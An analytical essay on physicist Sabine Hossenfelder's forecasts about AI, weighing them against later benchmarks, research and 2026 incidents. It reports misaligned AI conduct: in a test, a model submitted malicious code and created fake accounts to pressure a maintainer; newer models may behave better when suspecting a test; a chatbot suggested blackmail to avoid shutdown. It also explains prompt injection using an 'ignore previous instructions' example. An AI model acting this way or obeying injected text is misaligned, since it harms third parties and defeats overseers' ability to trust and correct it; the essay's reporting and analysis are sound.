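Hossenfelder ended the essay with a list of failed predictions. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky expected human-level machine intelligence within a few years. In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted that the technological singularity, an older name for the intelligence explosion, would happen within 30 years. She concluded that people in frontier research "vastly overestimate the pace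 at which the world can be changed."

Vinge does not quite belong on the list, because he also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. She chose the examples because they had failed, so they cannot show how often such forecasts fail.

Aschenbrenner's record is better evidence. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, most of his forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course by May 2026. He suggested that models would improve greatly if they could think for longer before answering, and OpenAI released its first model of that kind three months later. He also expected AI to master a benchmark of graduate-level science questions within another generation or two of models. The model he cited scored 60%, and by May 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.3%.

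His political forecasts did much worse. He wanted the US government to absorb the leading AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028, and expected Congress to spend trillions on it. Neither has happened, and the government has loosened its controls on chip exports, which he expected it to tighten. So Hossenfelder's warning was sound for institutions, but less so for chips and data centers, which it also covered.

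### Has the explosion begun?

AI has started to speed up AI research, as she and Aschenbrenner both expected. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied internal data from Anthropic, a leading AI company, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

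This is not an explosion, which would need each speed-up to cause the next. The estimate covers only one company and tasks with clear goals, but it counts against Hossenfelder's idea that energy and data would hold the process back, because progress accelerated while both were scarce.

AI has had little noticeable effect on the wider economy. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Hossenfelder predicted roughly this combination of fast-improving technology and slow change in the wider world.

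### Learning by interacting with the world

In an April 2025 video, Hossenfelder said that the new paradigm in AI would come from world models, which learn by interacting with the world and can keep learning after their training. New Savanna's *Sabrina Hossenfelder* (2025) transcribes the main passage. One early step was Genie 2, a Google DeepMind system trained on a large set of videos to generate interactive three-dimensional environments where other AI systems can practise. She found the approach plausible because human intelligence evolved through contact with the physical world. She expected the next big steps to be better reasoning and "not just more training".

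She explained her reasoning more fully to Brian Keating on Into the Impossible. She thought AI could in principle reach human-level intelligence without direct contact with physical reality, but that it would take a very long time. To learn what causes what, a system has to change things and see what happens, as people do from birth. It could do this with a simulated robot, since a supercomputer can simulate a billion years of practice at climbing stairs in a few days.

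Her timeline depends on whether simulations can replace real robots. If human-level AI needed large numbers of real robots, it would be as far off as the robot revolution, which she had put decades away. With simulation, it could arrive much sooner. But a simulated world contains only the physics that its makers put in or that the system picked up from video, and in 2024 she said video leaves out some of what AI needs.

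### Three "unfixable" problems

The titles of her videos are poor evidence of what she argues, and can make her seem to change her mind every few months. *We Are Underestimating AI* appeared in August 2025, and *Current AI Models have 3 Unfixable Problems* followed in October. Another, *AI's "Intelligence Explosion" Is Coming*, sounds like a retraction of the Nautilus essay. The October video is compatible with optimism about AI in general, because it is about the present kind of model. In the description, reproduced in Video Highlight's *Current AI Models have 3 Unfixable Problems*, she imagines a viewer saying that current models will eventually learn to reason like people. She answers "I don't think so", and calls the problems "fundamentally unsolvable".

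Machine-made summaries of *Current AI Models have 3 Unfixable Problems* by Video Highlight and BriefRead agree on what the problems are. The first is that current models are bound to a purpose, because developers train each one to find patterns in a particular kind of data, such as words or images. General intelligence would need an abstract thinking device that works on anything. Hossenfelder connected this with poor generalisation, meaning that a model can fill in between its examples but cannot go beyond them. She showed failed attempts to generate a video in which Jupiter uses a vacuum cleaner. The other two problems are hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact, and prompt injection, in which a model follows text hidden in its input as an instruction.

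Her remedy was a network for abstract reasoning that would accept any input and work in a logical language without words. She saw neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic, as a step towards it. This returned to the symbolic reasoning of her 2024 essay. She thought companies that relied on today's generative models, such as OpenAI, could be in trouble.

### Hallucination and the value of "I don't know"

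Hossenfelder said that a model hallucinates when the right answer is rare or missing in its training data. It produces words close to a correct answer, which may be false, rather than looking the answer up. She discussed a proposal made in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) by OpenAI researchers Kalai and colleagues. They argue that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for admitting ignorance, so a model does best by always guessing.

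They suggest taking points off for mistakes. Suppose a right answer gains one point, "I don't know" gains none and a wrong answer loses nine. If a model is right with probability *p*, answering earns it *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 90%. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy will therefore say "I don't know" when its confidence is below that level.

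Critics objected that users want answers. Hossenfelder saw merit in both positions. She thought hallucinations would never disappear, but that making them rarer would be good enough. That is a sensible view, but it means hallucination is not much of an obstacle to human-level AI, since people also misremember and guess.

In mathematics, developers can now partly work around hallucinations by having a model write its proof in Lean, a proof checker that rejects any invented step. Nothing comparable exists for legal briefs or biographies.

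### Prompt injection remains unsolved

Hossenfelder has been right about prompt injection so far. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. If an e-mail it is summarising contains an order to ignore previous instructions and write a poem, it may write the poem. She said that strict formatting and better instructions help but do not remove the weakness, and that people would not be able to trust such models with many tasks.

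In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers might never fully eliminate prompt injection, because a language model does not inherently distinguish between data and instructions. The same month OpenAI, writing about its own web browser, compared the problem to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

Companies have released AI agents despite this risk. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI has opened its personal agents, which can browse the web, send e-mail and make purchases, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Such an agent reads text written by strangers while it has access to its owner's accounts, so a successful injection can now do far more damage than making a model write an unwanted poem. But people fall for scams too, so this vulnerability is more a reason to limit what an agent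 may do on its own than a reason to think it cannot reach human-level intelligence.

### Can they go beyond their examples?

Generalisation matters most for the question of AGI, and the 2026 evidence on it is against her. The ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began, measure how well a system copes with tasks it has not seen before. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3%, according to Chollet and colleagues (May 2025) in *ARC-AGI-2*. In November 2026, the company's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

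In March 2026, five months after Hossenfelder's video, the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the aim. At the time, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). Companies may have trained their models on similar games, which would make the scores less impressive, but a system that could only fill in between its training examples should not have improved so much on games designed to be unfamiliar.

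Language models are also less tied to one kind of data than she supposed. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid. The best model, Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks. That is far from reliable, but moving a body is very different from continuing a text.

The mathematical results are even harder to explain as filling in gaps. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI published that month. They proved that, in the equations, a smooth outside force can drive a fluid's speed to infinity. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, so how much of the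 idea came from the agents is disputed.

An AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, which OpenAI released in November, is a cleaner example. Multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. Over decades, researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected the best possible value to be 2. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), the proof shows that it is exactly 9/4. A model that only blended what experts had written would have been more likely to support the answer they expected.

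Hossenfelder could reply that she was talking about earlier models. Developers have since added long written reasoning, training on checkable problems, proof checkers and large teams of agents, and in April 2025 she had predicted that better reasoning would matter more than further training. But the systems are still neural networks trained largely on text, not the machines that do logic without words that she thought necessary. Her own view may also have shifted. In October 2025 she named poor generalisation as an obstacle to using language models in research, but in her February 2026 video on theoretical physics she apparently gave them a much larger role in that field.

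## How dangerous does she think AI is?

Hossenfelder thinks AI could be extremely dangerous, but she worries more about the people who will control it than about AI turning on humanity.

### One of four man-made dangers

She discussed AI in the video *Human Extinction: What Are the Risks?* as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The video probably came out in late 2022, because her description of it advertises *Existential Physics*, published that August, as her new book, although a mirror site dates the video to December 2025.

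According to Summify's *Human Extinction*, a machine-generated summary, she named four human-made dangers: nuclear war, climate change, biotechnology and AI. A major nuclear war could kill up to 5 billion people, mostly through hunger. She thought climate change was unlikely to wipe people out by itself, since an economic collapse would also cut emissions. Her concern about AI was alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend and value. A misaligned AI might develop interests that conflict with human survival, and it might decide to get rid of people once it could sustain itself.

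She doubted that this would happen soon, because the most advanced AI needed ever larger supercomputers, which were hard to maintain and belonged to companies or governments. Her argument is partly right. An AI that depends on people to keep its machines running has a reason to keep those people alive. But it has no similar reason to obey them, and it could do a lot of harm over the internet from a computer that somebody else owns.

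She was stricter about a reassuring argument from her own field. Some people had feared that the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The usual reply was that cosmic rays collide with even more energy and the Earth is still here. Hossenfelder called this flawed, because anything cosmic rays produce moves fast relative to the Earth, whereas the collider could produce slow black holes. She still considered the collider safe, because it could make black holes only if established physics were wrong, but her reassurance about AI had no comparable theory behind it.

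She also distrusted attempts to put a number on man-made risks. For natural disasters, humanity's survival so far limits how high the estimated risk can plausibly be. Humans have been around for some 200,000 years, and they would have had less than a 10% chance of lasting that long if the risk of natural extinction were above 1 in 87,000 a year. Even this estimate could mislead if humanity has been lucky. AI has no track record on which to base a similar estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of a self-inflicted catastrophe at about 1 in 6 over the next hundred years, most of it from AI, and Hossenfelder objected that he gave no margin of error. She ended by naming human stupidity as the greatest existential risk.

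Around the same time she made a video attacking longtermists, who give great moral weight to future generations and therefore to preventing extinction. *A critique of longtermism by popular YouTube science channel*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes her as saying that to longtermists "a few million deaths are acceptable, so long as we don't go extinct". The original poster replied that longtermists find such deaths unacceptable and are only deciding where limited resources do the most good. One commenter called the video a political hit job. Another thought she had just repeated what newspapers were saying. Both noticed that she ended by approving of plans to protect the distant future. She objected to neglecting people who are alive now.

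### Who will own the best AI?

Hossenfelder expects some harm even from AI that obeys people. At the end of her March 2023 video about chatbots, according to TwinMind, she predicted that people would turn to AI for advice on their finances and relationships. Those who could pay would get better advice, free versions would make questionable suggestions, and big companies and governments would keep the best systems for themselves. She was sure this would widen the gap between rich and poor. She also said people were creating an intelligent species different from their own and risked causing their own extinction, which she apparently thought they would deserve. The remark sounds like a joke and is weak evidence of how likely she thought extinction was.

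In her June 2024 essay for Nautilus, she largely agreed with the second half of Aschenbrenner's forecast, which is about security. She wrote that governments "dramatically underestimate" how much AGI will change and how much power a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, will give to whoever has it. If they understood this, she argued, they would not let private companies develop AGI almost without restriction. She expected that once governments "wake up", they would seize whatever AGI they could get and severely limit its use. She joked that asking an AI to overthrow the United States government would then require security clearance.

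She stressed that she was predicting this and did not want it to happen. She has little of the dread that usually comes with such forecasts. Near the end of the essay she wrote, "I can't wait for superhuman intelligence."

Governments have paid far more attention to AI since then, but they have not seized it. The United States has left its leading AI companies in private hands, and one reason may be political. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes well-funded super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums) that want as few restrictions on the industry as possible. Their backers include Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the newspaper that the Trump administration pushes back against AI safety. Hossenfelder assumed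 that governments leave AI companies alone because they do not understand what is coming, but a government that understands it well may also leave them alone because it sees them as allies.

Her main fear is that people will use AI to rule the world. The outcome she forecasts would also make that more likely, because a government with sole control of a superintelligence would be in the best position to do it.

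### Would people misuse AI before AI misbehaved?

Aschenbrenner also discussed how hard it would be to align an intelligence far superior to ours. Hossenfelder agreed that this was a serious problem but did not think it was the most urgent one. She wrote that before worrying that AI will try to rule the world, "we need to worry about humans trying to abuse it to rule the world."

This makes good sense for AI that does what its users want. A perfectly obedient system would serve a dictator as well as anyone else, so solving alignment in that narrow sense would make misuse easier. It makes less sense for superintelligence, which is what she was writing about. A person would have to control a superintelligence to rule the world with it, and might lose that control if nobody knows how to align it. Someone who gave it weapons, money and access to computer networks to seize power would also be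 giving it the means to take power for itself.

Urgency also depends on how long a solution takes. If solving alignment takes 20 years of research and curbing misuse takes five years of lawmaking, alignment may be the more urgent problem even if misuse comes first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most uncompromising case for worrying about AI itself. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, a post about a video on the pair's 2025 book of the same name, summarizes their claim that the current path to superintelligent AI will kill everyone. They argue that developers train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing its goals into it, and that good behavior does not guarantee that it wants what the developers want. A superintelligence with even slightly different goals would have uses for the resources people need to live, and would be able to take them. Developers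 could not learn from this failure as they normally do, because nobody would be left to try again.

If they are right, it hardly matters who builds the superintelligence, because a well-meaning owner would lose control of it just as a tyrant would. But the argument depends on AI becoming powerful enough to overcome all resistance, and Hossenfelder expects energy, data and slow-moving institutions to hold it back. These limits would give people more time to notice and correct a badly aligned system, but also more time to abuse AI that still obeyed them. Her ordering of the risks therefore depends partly on her case against an intelligence explosion.

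### The Mythos 5 test

AI has already misbehaved without being asked to. In July 2026, while the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted.

The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When the researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance does not explain what it did. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of them may have behaved better because they suspected a test.

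The incident counts against the idea that alignment can wait, because Mythos 5 is not a superintelligence and had already deceived a stranger. But people had given it internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks for the test. Hossenfelder could fairly say that human decisions made the attack possible, and an attack on one software project is very far from an attempt to rule the world.

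There is similar evidence of misuse. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, cites research by the Midas Project linking a fake news site to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports the AI industry. The site reportedly used AI bots that posed as reporters to find damaging material on the industry's critics. People used AI to deceive in that case, whereas Mythos 5 set up its fake accounts without anyone telling it to. Tech Oversight described the site in May 2026, about two months before the Mythos 5 test, so the misuse came first, as Hossenfelder would have expected. But two incidents are too few to show which danger is more urgent.

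A full loss of control seems out of reach for now. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause one. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report came out before the Mythos 5 test, in which a model got into a real project and disguised who was behind the pressure on its maintainer. The model did not show that it could keep this up for long or prevent anyone from switching it off.

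### The offer of money

In early September 2026 Hossenfelder published a video called *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us*. No established news outlet appears to have reported the terms of the offer, who made it or how they responded to the video. She had never been a "doomer", someone who expects AI to destroy humanity, and her 2025 profile on FirstPrinciples says so.

Offers of this kind were common by then. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported that groups concerned about extinction were recruiting online creators, especially science educators. One of these groups, the British nonprofit ControlAI, uses its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, to call for a ban on developing the technology. All the videos on its own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTuber reached 1.6 million. The Future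 of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. A fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60% of their output for eight weeks to AI's effects on society, which could cover automation at work as well as catastrophe.

The other side also pays influencers. Tech Oversight says that Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, used outside firms to approach left-leaning lifestyle influencers, and that the resulting ads did not disclose who funded them. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that some creators accepted the offers and praised American AI, while others refused because they were uncomfortable with the focus on China or putting political messages into lifestyle videos.

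An argument isn't wrong just because someone was paid to make it. In 2024, Hossenfelder remarked that someone who makes money from AGI coming soon will naturally argue that it is, but she still called Aschenbrenner's argument "worth considering" and spent most of her essay on it. The offer she received should be no more reason to dismiss the danger than his investment firm was to dismiss his forecast.

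Payment makes it harder for viewers to tell what a presenter believes. Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science educators, made a paid episode of SciShow with the campaign group ControlAI, and it got 1.8 million views. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes all sides seriously but leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Hossenfelder also takes sponsorship, and her video on extinction ended with an advertisement for NordVPN, a privacy service. But her viewers could see that it was an advertisement, and NordVPN was not paying for her opinion on extinction. A campaign group that sponsors a video about its own cause comes much closer to buying an opinion.

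Creators also have reasons to exaggerate besides sponsorship. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It then drew 10 million views. Jarry's worry about Hossenfelder's channel, that an audience can pull a presenter towards more dramatic claims, also applies here.

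Within days of her video, people inside the industry gave the same warning. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

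Paid promotion does not explain these warnings. The industry's super PACs claim that safety campaigners want rules that would favor Anthropic, but this is an unlikely motive for Coxon, who had just left the company. Hossenfelder's objection to Ord's estimate also applies to Hubinger's, which is a personal judgment with no margin of error. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Still, not knowing the size of a risk is no reason to assume it is small. Hubinger and Christiano also know far more about how these systems behave than the YouTubers whom campaigners pay to talk about them.
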